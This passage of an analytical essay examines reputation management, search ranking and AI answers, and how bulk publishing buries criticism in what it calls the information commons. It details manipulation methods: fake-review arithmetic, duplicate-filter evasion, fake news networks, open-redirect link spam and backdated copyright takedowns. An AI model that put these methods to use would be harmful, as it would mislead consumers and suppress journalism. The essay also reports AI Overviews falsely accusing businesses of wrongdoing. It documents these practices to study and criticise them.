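# The economics of automated reputation management and its effects on public information

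## How a company's reputation forms online

Reputation management is paid work to change what people find when they look up a person, product or company. Public relations firms had done similar work through newspapers for decades. The online version became a separate trade in the mid-2000s, once a search for a company's name could bring up a stranger's complaint beside the company's own website. The main method is to publish so much favourable material that the complaint falls too far down the search results for most people to see.

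Companies now use AI language models to write the articles, profiles, social media posts and customer replies that shape their reputations online. Many present this as self-defence, since critics and rivals publish too, and a company that stays silent leaves them to describe it. If most companies reason this way, each may protect itself, but the public may end up knowing less than if none had done this.

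### Why buyers look things up

A buyer can judge a table before paying for it, but a guest learns the quality of a hotel stay only by staying there, so economists call the stay an experience good. Therapy is even harder to judge, because the patient may never know whether another therapist would have done better. In such markets the seller knows more than the buyer and has a motive to exaggerate, so the buyer looks for information from people with no stake in the sale. Reviews, search results and chatbot answers offer this at almost no cost. Buyers value them for their independent content, meaning pages, posts and reviews by people whom the subject neither pays nor controls. That trust also makes them worth manipulating, because praise that seems to come from a stranger can persuade a buyer when an advertisement would not.

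*Scrub-a-dub-Web* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2010) describes a Philadelphia psychotherapist who began to see fewer new patients in late 2006, after 20 years in practice. When he searched for his own name, the top results questioned his credentials. He had earned his doctorate by distance learning from an institution that later closed, and a consumer health blogger had more or less called him a quack. He paid a few hundred dollars to ReputationDefender, then a young company, and within weeks the same search brought up biographies and a blog entry that presented him as a respected professional. Nobody measured how many patients the old results had lost him, so the case is only an anecdote about buyers' behaviour. The new results restored his livelihood but hid a warning that some prospective patients would have wanted to consider.

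Employers, like buyers, act on what they find online. The same article reports a Microsoft-commissioned survey of 275 American recruiters and personnel managers, 70 percent of whom had turned down candidates because of information on the web.

### How a search engine orders pages

Google, the dominant search engine, keeps an index of hundreds of billions of pages and ranks them for each query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes the process. Software first works out what the searcher means, so that a query about how to "change" a laptop's brightness also matches a manual that says "adjust". It then estimates each page's relevance, most simply by checking whether the query's words appear in the headings and text, and refines the estimate with anonymised data on how earlier searchers behaved. Among the relevant pages, it favours those with signs of expertise and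 trustworthiness. Ease of use on a phone, loading speed and the searcher's location also affect the ranking.

Google says its relevance signals do not assess a page's viewpoint, so an investigation into a company and its own flattering profile can be equally relevant to a search for the company's name. Which one ranks higher depends mostly on authority, which comes in large part from links.

The original rule for links, PageRank, dates from 1998 and the work of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. It gives page A the score

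PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links leaving page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to. A prominent page with a score of 10 and five outgoing links passes 1.7 points through each link. An obscure page with a score of 0.2 and five links passes 0.034, so links from fifty such pages add as much as one link from the prominent page. Anyone can create fifty obscure pages, which is easier than getting a link from a university or a newspaper.

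According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, Google still uses PageRank, though the system has changed a good deal. Google also uses signals for whole sites, so a page gains some standing from the site that hosts it but is not guaranteed a high place. Its software drops near-duplicates and usually shows no more than two listings from one site among the top results. To occupy ten places, a company therefore usually needs differing pages on at least five sites.

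A company can pay for search engine optimisation (SEO), which means shaping pages and links so that search engines rank the pages higher. It cannot buy a place in Google's ranked results directly, because Google keeps those results separate from advertisements.

### What goes into a star rating

The simplest rating is an average. Google computes the score of a restaurant or shop as the mean of all ratings that it has published for that business. If n reviews have a mean of m stars, the number of extra five-star reviews that lifts the mean to a target t is

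k = n × (t − m) / (5 − t)

A café with 40 reviews averaging 3.6 stars needs 30 new five-star reviews to reach 4.2, while a chain with 4,000 reviews and the same average needs 3,000. Small businesses' ratings are therefore the cheapest to change, and strangers are least likely to know anything else about these businesses. In both cases, the complaints remain posted but make up a smaller share of the reviews.

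Amazon calculates ratings with a statistical model instead of a simple average, giving more weight to recent reviews and to reviews from verified purchases. According to a moderator on the Amazon Seller Forums, a rating without a verified purchase does not count until the customer adds text, an image or a video. Favoring verified purchases makes false reviews more expensive, but favoring recent reviews makes manipulation easier, since a burst of new praise counts for more than an equal amount of old criticism. Amazon also shows shoppers a short AI summary of what reviewers commonly mention, so many readers first see the reviews in condensed form.

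### How an AI answer draws on the web

An AI answer is a reply that a chatbot or search engine writes from sources it retrieves. Google's AI Overviews, the paragraphs that appear above the ordinary links, are the most familiar kind. Google's guide for website owners explains the procedure:

1. The model turns one question into several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce searches for the best herbicides, for weed removal without chemicals and for prevention.
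2. The ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for these searches from the same index that serves the rest of Google Search.
3. The model goes through the retrieved pages and writes a response, with links to some of them.

According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT works in a similar way. It sometimes relies on outside search providers, typically rewriting the user's question as one or more targeted queries, and may send more specific queries after reviewing the first results. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that any website will appear and warns that results can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. A chatbot can also answer without searching, using what its model learned in training, so it may mention an old lawsuit that many sites reported before the training data ended, regardless of what current search results show.

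Fan-out could make criticism of a company more or less visible. If someone asks whether a firm is reliable, the model might search for complaints and find pages that would be on page three of a search for the firm's name. But the reader gets a summary instead of a list of results. Jones (2026) points out in *AI reputation management*, a contributed article that promotes a reputation firm, that nobody can push a one-paragraph summary to page two. On a results page, a hostile headline appears beside a friendly one, and a reader can see that they disagree. In an AI answer, the model determines how much of that disagreement the reader sees.

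AI systems differ in how favorably they describe companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google's AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand*, reported on a study of hundreds of millions of prompts in which Google's AI Overviews were more often negative about brands than ChatGPT. A company that monitors only one of these systems may have a poor idea of what its customers read.

### The reputation industry

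Michael Fertik, who had a background in law and technology, launched ReputationDefender in California in October 2006, and it still advertises itself as the first business in its field. By the end of 2007 it had attracted more than 4,000 clients from about 28 countries, according to Entrepreneur's *Safety 'Net* (2008). Fertik compared the service to antivirus software. In an interview with WBUR (2011), by which time the firm had renamed itself Reputation.com, he described the typical customer as a job seeker. He also had a growing number of corporate customers, many of whom wanted to bury a bad quarter of earnings. From early on, then, the trade served clients who wanted to hide accurate news that investors and suppliers had good reason to look for.

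The types of service have changed little since then. Firms monitor what appears about a client and answer reviews for the client. Some also gather reviews. A dental surgeon near Philadelphia paid $3,000 for a year in which a contractor posted praise from his actual patients to doctor-review sites. Firms also ask websites to remove material, though in 2010 such requests seldom succeeded. Business Insider, summarizing a New York Times investigation, put the price of removing one set of false posts from complaint sites at about $20,000, and noted that the people who sold removals often had close links to the people who ran the sites.

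When reputation management firms can't get an unwanted page removed, they post websites, news releases, blogs and profiles about the client and optimise them to outrank it, because they assume few people look past the second page of results. ReputationDefender created as many as 100 blogs for one client, with her name in different combinations in their addresses.

Expensive firms do this work more carefully. *How a secretive firm tried (and failed) to fix an Epstein friend's* (2026), a New York Times investigation which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the methods of Terakeet, a firm in Syracuse, New York. It draws on internal documents, recordings and interviews with 20 current and former employees. One client, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador to Washington, wanted a damaging 2017 article in The Intercept off the first page of search results. Terakeet built him a personal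 website and wrote several profiles of him, each different because Google filters out duplicates. It supplied the profiles to institutions he had ties to, including the Milken Institute, the Special Olympics and Harvard's Kennedy School, and to a directory that charges up to $4,000 a year for a page. The profiles also linked to favourable blog posts by Terakeet's staff.

Each step of the campaign exploits a feature of the ranking system. Distinct text gets past the duplicate filter, using many hosts gets around the limit on listings per site, and respected hosts lend authority. The Emirates paid more than $6 million from 2020 through 2022. By 2023 the article had dropped to page two, and in 2026 most users would find it on page five. Some of that drop might be due to the article's age alone, since Google favours fresh pages for some queries, and no one can observe how the article would have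 ranked without the campaign.

For another client Terakeet could not dislodge a critical article in Forbes, so it raised other Forbes stories about him above it.

Prices for online reputation management range from small sums to the budget of a small newsroom. The tiers below come from Everything-PR's *Online Reputation Management Cost* (2026). Everything-PR is a trade site that carries advertisements for the public relations agency 5W and includes 5W's fees in its benchmarks, so its figures are a guide to asking prices but not to results.

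| Tier | Typical price | What the fee buys |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About $100 to $400 a month and up | Tools to track mentions, reviews and search results; the customer does the work |
| Managed programme | About $1,500 to $10,000 a month | A firm that writes content, handles reviews and does the SEO |
| Enterprise and executive | $5,000 a month to six figures a year | Continuous work for corporations and prominent people |
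| Bespoke | Millions a year | A discreet custom operation, such as Terakeet's at $5 million to $10 million |

By 2026 the industry had also begun to sell influence over AI answers. In November of that year, Everything-PR's *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (2026) compared the published offers of eight reputation brands, which belong to no more than six companies. Three advertised services specific to AI. Status Labs offers to create content that models are likely to draw on, format it as questions and answers, place it on high-authority sites, and monitor the models' answers. NetReputation runs a fixed set of prompts through several chatbots every month and reports which citations the client has gained or lost. None of the eight guaranteed to remove a particular statement from a chatbot's answers, and NetReputation tells customers that it doesn't control any AI platform.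 Gen Digital, the security company that now owns ReputationDefender, has moved towards producing content itself. In March 2026 its Norton brand launched an AI tool that helps professionals build their presence on X and LinkedIn, according to BriefGlance's *Norton's Revamp Aims to Solve AI's Authenticity Problem for Professionals* (2026).

Sellers of reputation services like to describe AI search as a clean break from older methods. In *How AI Search Is Changing Online Reputation Management for Small Businesses*, an article sponsored by the reputation firm Erase.com, Uzialko (2026) summed up the old formula as publishing positive content, building links and pushing unfavourable results to page two, and said that era was ending. Google, however, says that AI Overviews retrieve pages through its ordinary ranking systems. If so, a favourable profile that ranks well is also one that the model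 draws on. Google would like companies to believe that tricks aimed at AI answers are a waste of money, but it built the system it is describing, while the reputation firms have a new service to sell.

### What AI does to the cost

Search Engine Land's *AI and online reputation*, a contributed industry article that urges companies to adopt AI tools, says that outranking a harmful search result once required teams of writers, public relations staff and SEO specialists, and could take months or years. It contrasts this with tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now generate optimised articles, press releases and social media posts within minutes. The comparison covers time and labour, not money, and comes from the selling side, but there is little doubt that these tools reduce both.

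AI pushes the cost of writing each item in a campaign towards zero, but it does much less to lower the cost of placing the item where readers will see it. If a writer charges $300 for an executive profile (an invented figure) and the directory that hosts it charges $4,000 a year, free writing cuts the cost of that item by about 7 percent. Placement is already almost free for a post on the company's own blog, or for a review on a platform that doesn't ask for proof of purchase, so free writing removes almost the entire cost. The first effect of cheap text should therefore be much more material in the places where it is easiest to publish.

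Language models make it easier to produce varied text as well as more of it. Terakeet's writers had to write each version of a profile separately to get past the duplicate filter, but a language model can produce fifty versions as easily as one. Some placement costs may fall too, since the Search Engine Land article also recommends using AI to find and win links from respected sites. Language models help honest reviewers less, because most of the work in a useful review is buying the product and using it for a while, and a model can do neither.

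The cost of writing has fallen, but reputation firms' fees have not clearly fallen with it. In 2010 the firms charged from a few dollars to a few thousand dollars a month. In a 2026 survey of more than 250 American marketing and sales professionals, cited by Everything-PR, 72 percent of businesses paid between $100 and $10,000. The two ranges come from different mixes of customers and ignore inflation, so they can't establish a trend. Clients may always have paid mostly for placement, contacts and discretion, or firms may have kept the savings from cheaper writing. The figures fit both explanations equally well.

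## What counts as defensive flooding

Defensive flooding means publishing content in bulk, mainly to push down criticism or avoid falling behind rivals. Informing readers is at most a minor aim. The tactic works by adding material, and a campaign must have three features to qualify.

One feature of defensive flooding is volume. The publisher puts out more items for the same search than a reader needs to learn what they contain. There is no fixed threshold, but a reader learns roughly as much from one profile of an ambassador as from ten reworded versions. Because Google limits how many listings it shows per site, high volume tends to involve many sites as well as many pages.

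The content must also be favourable or distracting. Favourable content praises the client. Distracting content need not praise anyone, but it gives the search engine other results to show for the client's name, such as pages about a namesake.

Finally, the publisher's main purpose must be to protect a position. A rough test is whether the publisher would still have paid for the material if it could not have displaced other content. The publisher need not be in the right, since a convicted criminal and a slandered shopkeeper can both defend their search results.

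Defensive intent is hard to identify when companies compete. A software firm that publishes a list of the best products in its field, with its own at the top, may want new customers or may be responding to fear of its rivals' lists. The first page of search results has about ten places, so a firm that gains one displaces another, and the displaced firm can honestly call its own burst of publishing defensive.

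### Neighbouring practices

Defensive flooding usually avoids the disputed subject, because a page that mentions an accusation also spreads it. A correction, by contrast, names the statement it disputes. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a restaurant failed a health inspection, one page showing the restaurant's certificate is enough to correct it, and a reader who finds both knows more than before.

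An advertisement appears in space that the seller has bought and the platform has labelled, so readers know whose opinion they are getting. Flooding targets the unlabelled results, where readers expect independent content.

Astroturfing is paid promotion disguised as the opinion of ordinary people. The disguise defines it, so a hotel owner who reviews his own hotel once under a false name is astroturfing but not flooding. A company can also flood without disguise, for instance by answering a scandal with 200 cheerful press releases under its own name. Many campaigns combine the two, for instance with batches of fake reviews or planted posts on Reddit.

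Defensive flooding differs from an attack, which changes what people find about somebody else. It also differs from removal, whether by legal demand or polite request, which takes a page away. Flooding leaves the page in place but makes it harder to find, so a journalist or a bank's compliance officer can still reach it by searching harder.

### Reading motive from the outside

A company accused of flooding can nearly always reply that it was telling people about its work, and only the company knows whether that was the reason. Outsiders learn about motive mostly from leaks and forced disclosures. These are candid but unrepresentative, because they tend to involve clients notorious enough for somebody to leak or seize their files, while campaigns for dentists or software firms leave no such record.

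In ordinary cases, researchers have to rely on outward signs. If a company that had published little for years puts out forty articles in the month after a damaging report, the articles look like a response to the report. It's also suspicious if none of them mentions it. Some items have no plausible audience, such as an article on Korean pop music that happens to contain the name of a surveillance company. Others appear on sites that pose as unrelated publications but share servers, owners or copyright notices, or on sites that receive thousands of links from websites unrelated to the subject.

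Each of these signs can be misleading. A product launch may coincide with a scandal by chance, and companies with little to hide also leave lawsuits off their home pages. Cheap AI text also weakens one inference. When every article cost money, publishing many that hardly anyone would read suggested that a company wanted something other than readers. Now a company may publish just as many out of habit, because its marketing software makes it easy. Several signs together can identify a probable flood, but they seldom show why any single page exists.

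### Jeffrey Epstein's search results

In September 2010, Al Seckel, an acquaintance of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, emailed him to ask whether he wanted the bad material under his name on Google to disappear. Epstein, who had left jail about a year earlier after a conviction for sex crimes involving a minor, said yes within two hours. Hsu and Bensinger (2026) reconstructed the campaign for The New York Times in *Inside Jeffrey Epstein's push to cleanse his past online*, using some of his emails, which Congress released in 2025, and millions of files that the Justice Department released in January 2026.

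Seckel counted more than 75 pages of derogatory Google results about Jeffrey Epstein. His team built sites such as jeffreyepstein.org and jeffreyepsteinfoundation.com, which presented Epstein as a philanthropist who loved science. It also promoted pages about other people named Jeffrey Epstein, including a hair transplant surgeon and a former Oracle finance chief, and invented another Jeffrey Epstein with a sports website. Writers in the Philippines rewrote the copy hundreds of times because Seckel thought the pages would fail if they looked forced.

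The purpose is unusually clear in Epstein's case because the contractors put it in writing. In February 2012 a firm called Integrity Defenders said in an email that it would create numerous sites and links, "eventually displacing the negative content". It also proposed to promote Epstein's namesakes so that the search results for his name would not all be about him. Smallbones quotes the email in *Epstein's obsessions*, an article for the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Later that year another firm, Reputation Changer, offered to "flood the first four pages of Google, Bing and Yahoo".

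Other parts of the campaign fall outside the definition. Epstein's helpers used networks of fake accounts to edit his Wikipedia entry, and in November 2010 they replaced his mug shot with a flattering photograph. These edits changed an existing article without adding to the volume of content. Another tactic was to request removal. In 2013 a representative of his foundation asked Business Insider to take down the mug shot, saying that old negative press was hurting funding for medical research. *New emails show how Epstein used the media to rehab his reputation* (Tani, 2026) reports, based on the released emails, that an editor swapped the picture.

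These methods supported one another, though. One correspondent told Epstein that the only way to get kinder material into a closely watched Wikipedia entry was to cite favourable press. Epstein's team placed flattering articles in Forbes and HuffPost, which accepted outside contributors at the time, and checked whether they displaced news of his crimes on Google. The same article could therefore appear in search results and be cited on Wikipedia.

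Epstein paid little by industry standards. He gave one search specialist at least $22,500, paid Integrity Defenders $2,499 and bought a one-month trial with Reputation Changer for $12,500. Another specialist, hired in July 2013, billed him nearly $51,000 over seven months. These payments total about $88,000, while the United Arab Emirates spent more than $6 million on an ambassador's search results. Epstein constantly complained about his results. In March 2012 he thought they looked worse than the month before, and in 2014 he told the specialist that they were "still very bad". Seckel counted 27 editors who watched Epstein's Wikipedia entry and often reversed his team's changes within 15 minutes.

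It's hard to say how many people the campaign misled. The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted $750,000 from Epstein between 2012 and 2017. Investigators later commissioned by the university named edits to his Wikipedia entry as a possible influence on that decision. This is the best evidence of an effect, but it concerns the edits, not the flood of websites. Some of Epstein's acquaintances have since said they knew nothing of his conviction, but they would have reason to say so even if they had known.

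### Eliminalia's newspapers

Eliminalia, a Barcelona company founded in 2013, promised to erase its clients' pasts. Someone leaked nearly 50,000 of its internal documents to Forbidden Stories, a French nonprofit newsroom, which shared them with dozens of other outlets. In *The Gravediggers*, Rueckert (2023) described a list of around 1,500 current and former clients, including convicted criminals, a spyware company and a doctor who had reportedly run a torture centre under Chile's dictatorship.

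In January 2022 Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that hosts the websites of independent media, separately came across the fake newspapers, a group of news sites registered to a company on the Caribbean island of Nevis. It eventually counted 622 of them, with names such as London Uncensored and Taiwan Times, and found 3,350 articles on them that named Eliminalia's clients, an average of five or six per site. To make the sites look real, the operators also filled them with stories copied from genuine newspapers.

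Many of the client articles contained almost no information about the client. According to Qurium's *Director of Eliminalia once again involved* (2023), they combined customers' names with pop music, combat sports and recipes. Area, an Italian maker of surveillance equipment, hired Eliminalia to deal with 72 media reports that the United States had fined it for illegally providing equipment to Syria. Area's name soon began to appear in articles about K-pop, blockchain and other subjects. Other articles attached a different biography to the client's name. A search for a man accused of working with drug cartels, a charge that prosecutors later dropped, brought up a chihuahua expert of the same name. In a 2019 email, an Eliminalia employee told a client that the firm would publish neutral or positive articles about an imaginary namesake with a distinguished career.

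Articles on unknown sites rank poorly without links, so the operators created links too. In July 2022 a guest account posted 7,000 comments within hours on the message board of a student group at a Massachusetts community college. The comments contained more than 2 million links that seemed to lead to respected sites such as Stanford's or NASA's. They were open redirects, which exploit a flaw in a trusted site to send visitors on to another, here the fake newspapers. Google told Forbidden Stories that such links don't guarantee a better ranking, but Rueckert reports that the fake articles outranked real ones for several clients, at least for a time.

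Qurium attributes the whole network to Eliminalia. Its evidence includes shared technical infrastructure and one site's registration, which had passed to the director of Eliminalia's Ukrainian company by January 2023. Rueckert considers that link too weak to tie every site to the firm, though he also found that Eliminalia offered clients fake articles of the same kind.

There is less doubt about the purpose. OCCRP's *Eliminalia* (2023), by a network of journalists who cover organised crime and corruption, cites a contract in which the firm undertook to push "unwanted information" down to the third page of search results. What clients ordered points the same way, because they came with lists of items they wanted gone:

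| Client | Items on the list | Paid | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, the Italian surveillance company | 72 | At least €100,000 | About €1,400 |
| Founder of Grupo Altavista, a technology company | 13 | €12,000 to €13,000 | Just under €1,000 |
| Spanish businessman whose conviction a court later overturned | 18 | €15,600 | About €870 |
| Convicted money launderer | 79 | €30,000 | About €380 |
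| Mexican union leader | About 300 | €110,000 | About €370 |

The totals come from the leaked records, as reported by Rueckert and OCCRP, and the last column is simple division. The fees covered removal attempts as well as flooding, so the cost of the flooding alone is unknown. Clients may also not have known what they were buying. Area told OCCRP that it had hired the firm to remove content by legal means only, because many of the reports were wrong.

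### Removal by false copyright claim

Eliminalia's fake newspapers also helped it get real articles deleted. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, a hosting company avoids liability for pirated material if it acts promptly on complaints. Someone copies a critical article onto another site, backdates the copy to before the original, and complains to the original's host that the journalist stole it. The host sees two identical texts and has a legal reason to side with whoever complained.

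Daniel Sánchez, a reporter at the small Mexican outlet Página 66, wrote in January 2018 about a surveillance contractor owned by Grupo Altavista. The group's founder hired Eliminalia in April 2019. In January 2020 Página 66's American host, Digital Ocean, received a copyright complaint that pointed to a backdated copy of the article. Digital Ocean told Sánchez to delete the original or lose the whole site. He appealed, lost, and deleted it. Reversing the decision would have meant appearing in court in Arizona, which he couldn't afford. The marketing consultant named in the complaint says somebody used his name without his knowledge.

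OCCRP found that one of its investigations, about Venezuelan energy contracts, had been copied and backdated on a fake news site. Lumen, a Harvard database of takedown requests, receives more than 7,000 a day, most of which may be proper. Shreya Tewari, a Lumen researcher, found more than 300 articles that this tactic had illegitimately removed from the web.

According to Tord Lundström, Qurium's technical director, Eliminalia wrote first to the journalist, then to the hosting company, and if both refused, it tried to bury the article in search results. This flooding was a fallback, which may be why it so often appears alongside threats and false claims. It needs nobody's consent, so it still works against a newspaper that stands by its story.

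### When the accusation is false

Epstein's conviction was a matter of public record, so we can learn little from his campaign about clients who have been wronged. Reputation management is easiest to defend when the client is a person or company facing false claims online.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is a well-documented example. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancellations, and former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the state had never sued Wolf River. The accusation came from Google's AI Overviews. In the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the company compares the overviews with the four sources Google cited for the main claim. Two of these, a notice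 from the attorney general and a radio station's news story, concerned a real 2022 case against other solar companies and lenders and never mentioned Wolf River. The other two, a newspaper article and a customer review, did not report a lawsuit against it.

Google's search box then suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to anyone who typed the company's name, which led more people to the false answers. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that in March 2025 one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract and a nonprofit withdrew from projects worth $174,044, even though the company had assured customers that the lawsuit did not exist. Competitors also mentioned the supposed lawsuit in sales meetings. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the error, but a version of the claim still appeared in a search in November 2025.

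The company estimates that it lost $24.7 million in sales in 2024, far more than the roughly $388,000 in cancelled contracts that it documented. It sued in March 2025. Ten months later, the two sides had settled only which court would hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had asked too late for a transfer, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

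In January 2026, people who searched for two Munich publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam" read in an AI Overview that the business was known for dubious practices. The overview had confused it with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. They sent Google a lawyer's letter on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks after they filled it in, Google asked for more information. On May 28 the regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements. Google said it would appeal (Connor 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

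The court also identified the gap in which the reputation industry operates. When a newspaper prints a falsehood, the victim can demand a correction from the newspaper. In this case no website had made the false statement, so the publishers could ask only Google for a correction.

Sellers of reputation management would add that a company in this position cannot wait a year for a judge to rule, but it can publish accurate pages for the AI system to retrieve and encourage real customers to write about their experience. On this view, publishing more is a right of reply, used in the only place where people will read the reply, and the public gains information if the pages are accurate.

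Anthony Will, who runs a reputation firm, makes a version of this case in Search Engine Land's *Why AI search is your new reputation risk*. He describes an unnamed finance company that had a good rating on Trustpilot, but whose Google AI Overview mentioned mixed reviews and customer service complaints drawn from an old Reddit thread. Will says the company had solved those problems almost ten years earlier, and he partly blames the overview on a shortage of well-organised positive content. His remedies include answering claims where people make them, publishing policies and answers to common questions, and earning mentions from credible third parties. Most of this is ordinary correction. He also says AI systems favour the claim repeated most often over the most accurate one, and if he is right, a single correction will not be enough. He offers no measurements, and no evidence beyond his own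 account that the complaints were out of date.

Demand for such help is likely to grow. In *Google AI Overviews For Brands & Its Reputation Management Issue*, Schwartz (2026) reported in December that Google's overviews of well-known brands increasingly include a section on reputation, which is often unfavourable after a run of bad press or customer complaints. His examples include Zara, Lululemon and Google. Some of these summaries are presumably fair, but a company that dislikes a fair summary can buy the same services as one that has been libelled.

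The right of reply is a good argument for publishing a correction but a weaker one for publishing in bulk. The AI Overview about Wolf River was wrong even though it cited the attorney general's notice, which named the companies in the case, so a shortage of accurate pages did not cause the error. More pages about Wolf River might have helped or might have given the system more text to misinterpret, and nobody has tested which. In the Munich case, later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the disreputable company, but Google attributed the change to a revision by machine learning, and nothing in the judgment suggests that new publicity helped.

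Bulk publishing also pushes down genuine criticism along with falsehoods. Google defended itself by citing genuine reviews in which customers of one of the publishers complained of poor service and of subscriptions they had paid for but not received. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court found that these reviews did not support the accusation of fraud. But a person deciding whether to subscribe would want to read them. A page that says "we are not the company in that fraud case" corrects the falsehood and leaves the reviews where they were, whereas thirty pages praising the publisher's books would push both down.

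An honest company may still prefer publishing favourable pages on other subjects to issuing a correction. A correction repeats the accusation to people who had never heard it, and some of them will remember the accusation better than the denial. Favourable pages avoid this risk. A libelled company and a guilty one can therefore choose the same tactic for similar reasons, and a reader who sees only the pages cannot tell them apart.

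### Falsehood, concealment or volume

These cases leave open what makes a flood harmful, because much of the material was not false. Eliminalia invented poets and dog experts, but the former Oracle executive was a real person, and the pages about him that Epstein's team promoted may well have been accurate. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* describes how Eliminalia also copied entire news sites to similar addresses, using software to leave out the articles that clients had paid to hide. Even if every story on such a copy were true, its readers would be misinformed.

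Concealed authorship could explain some of the harm, but a flood under the client's own name would still keep other pages out of view. A signed page takes up as much room on the first page of results as an unsigned one, so a reader who discounts all ten results still hasn't seen the eleventh. Disclosure does help readers judge the pages they see. Those who knew that a solar company had written the praise they were reading could discount it, while readers of London Uncensored did not know that anyone had paid for its articles.

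The remaining factor is volume. Suppose Wolf River published fifty accurate pages under its own name, and they pushed fifty accurate customer complaints out of sight. A fact-checker would find no errors in the pages, and they would already satisfy a rule requiring disclosure. Does the harm depend on falsehood, concealed authorship, or volume alone? If volume is enough, inspecting the pages one at a time will never reveal the harm, which is that readers no longer find the complaints.

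## What the information commons is and how it is damaged

The information commons is the shared stock of findable information that many people use and contribute to and that no single firm owns. It includes reviews, forum threads, news archives, Wikipedia entries and the ordinary web pages that search engines and chatbots draw on. A flood of pages can harm it even if the pages are accurate.

The idea of a commons comes from research on pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom extended it to knowledge in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources. Hess and Ostrom define a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is prone to social dilemmas, in which choices that suit each member leave the group worse off. They began with scholarly work but came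 to count all intelligible ideas, information and data as knowledge, so hotel reviews fit their definition too. They also warn that a commons can turn out well or badly.

### What use diminishes and what it does not

Pollock points out in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that the comparison with a pasture has a weakness. A cow eats grass that another cow might have eaten, but someone who learns a fact takes nothing from the people who already know it. Pollock concludes that overuse cannot destroy a knowledge commons. Levine, in a chapter of Hess and Ostrom's book, finds the same thought in Thomas Jefferson, who held that he could teach someone an idea without having any less of it.

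*Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) separates ideas from the artifacts that carry them, such as books and web pages, and from the facilities that store and deliver artifacts, such as libraries and the internet. It also sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people out and by whether one person's use leaves less for others. It is hard to keep anyone from seeing a sunset, and watching it does not use it up. It is also hard to keep farmers out of an irrigation system, but the water one farmer takes is no longer available to others. Goods like the irrigation system are common-pool resources, which are subject to congestion, overuse and pollution.

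A million people can know that a hotel has bedbugs without leaving less of that knowledge for anyone else, so the fact cannot be overused. Firms can overuse places on the first page of search results, readers' time and volunteer moderators' time, because each firm's use leaves less for everybody else. Each place in the results holds one listing at a time, a minute a reader spends on one page is unavailable for another, and an hour a moderator spends deleting planted posts is unavailable for other work.

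Hess and Ostrom note that a private company can own a common-pool resource, so Google's ownership of its results page doesn't exclude the page from the commons. Ownership lets Google limit crowding, but it doesn't make places on the page any less scarce.

Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, worked out what happens to attention when any sender can claim it. Their main examples were junk mail and telemarketing. In the United States, they noted, 46 percent of bulk mail went to landfill or recycling unopened. In their model a recipient cannot tell letters apart before opening them. If firms send n letters and she opens φ of them, each letter has a φ/n chance of being read, and firms keep joining in until the last one only just covers its cost:

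(φ / n) × π(n) = γ

Here π(n) is what the last sender earns if the recipient opens its letter, and γ is the cost of sending one. In a simplified case, she always opens ten letters, and each opened letter earns its sender $100. If a letter costs $50 to send, firms send 20 and she opens half of them. If the cost falls to $5, they send 200 and she opens one in twenty. No sender takes into account that its letter makes every other letter less likely to be opened. In the full model, she also opens fewer letters when she expects their average quality to be poor, so she throws away good letters along with bad ones. Search engines rank results and mailboxes don't, so the model fits search only to the extent that publishers can influence the ranking.

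### Four kinds of damage

Planted pages may lead readers to believe something false. For example, a patient might choose a surgeon because an invented directory lists him as an award winner. Researchers can measure false beliefs by showing one group search results with the planted pages and another group the results without them, then asking both groups questions with checkable answers. Economists can also estimate how much money people lose by choosing a worse product, and some have done so for fake reviews.

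Readers may also stop believing true claims. For example, people who have seen fake reviews elsewhere may assume that a new bakery bought its thirty honest five-star reviews. A test that used only false claims would not detect this harm, because a reader who believed nothing would get full marks. A better measure is the share of true claims that readers accept minus the share of false claims that they accept. A reader who accepts 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones scores 40. After some bad experiences, she may accept only 30 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, which lowers her score to 20 even though she believes fewer false claims.

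*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models trust as a stock that misleading content wears down, so that long exposure can leave a society stuck at a low level of trust. Checking claims could slow the decline because it makes signs of quality more reliable for everybody, but people check too little because they aren't compensated for that benefit to others. The model is theoretical, so it offers a mechanism for the decline but no evidence of how fast it happens.

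A flood can also crowd independent content out of view without changing what anyone believes about the pages that remain. Suppose hikers complain in a forum about a leaking tent, and their thread falls from fourth place to fourteenth after the manufacturer and its partners publish ten buying guides. The simplest measure is the number of independent pages among the first ten results. Zhang and Zhang propose a broader one, which allows for filtering and for the prominence that a platform gives each type of content:

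polluted share = (a × miss rate × L) / (b × H + a × miss rate × L)

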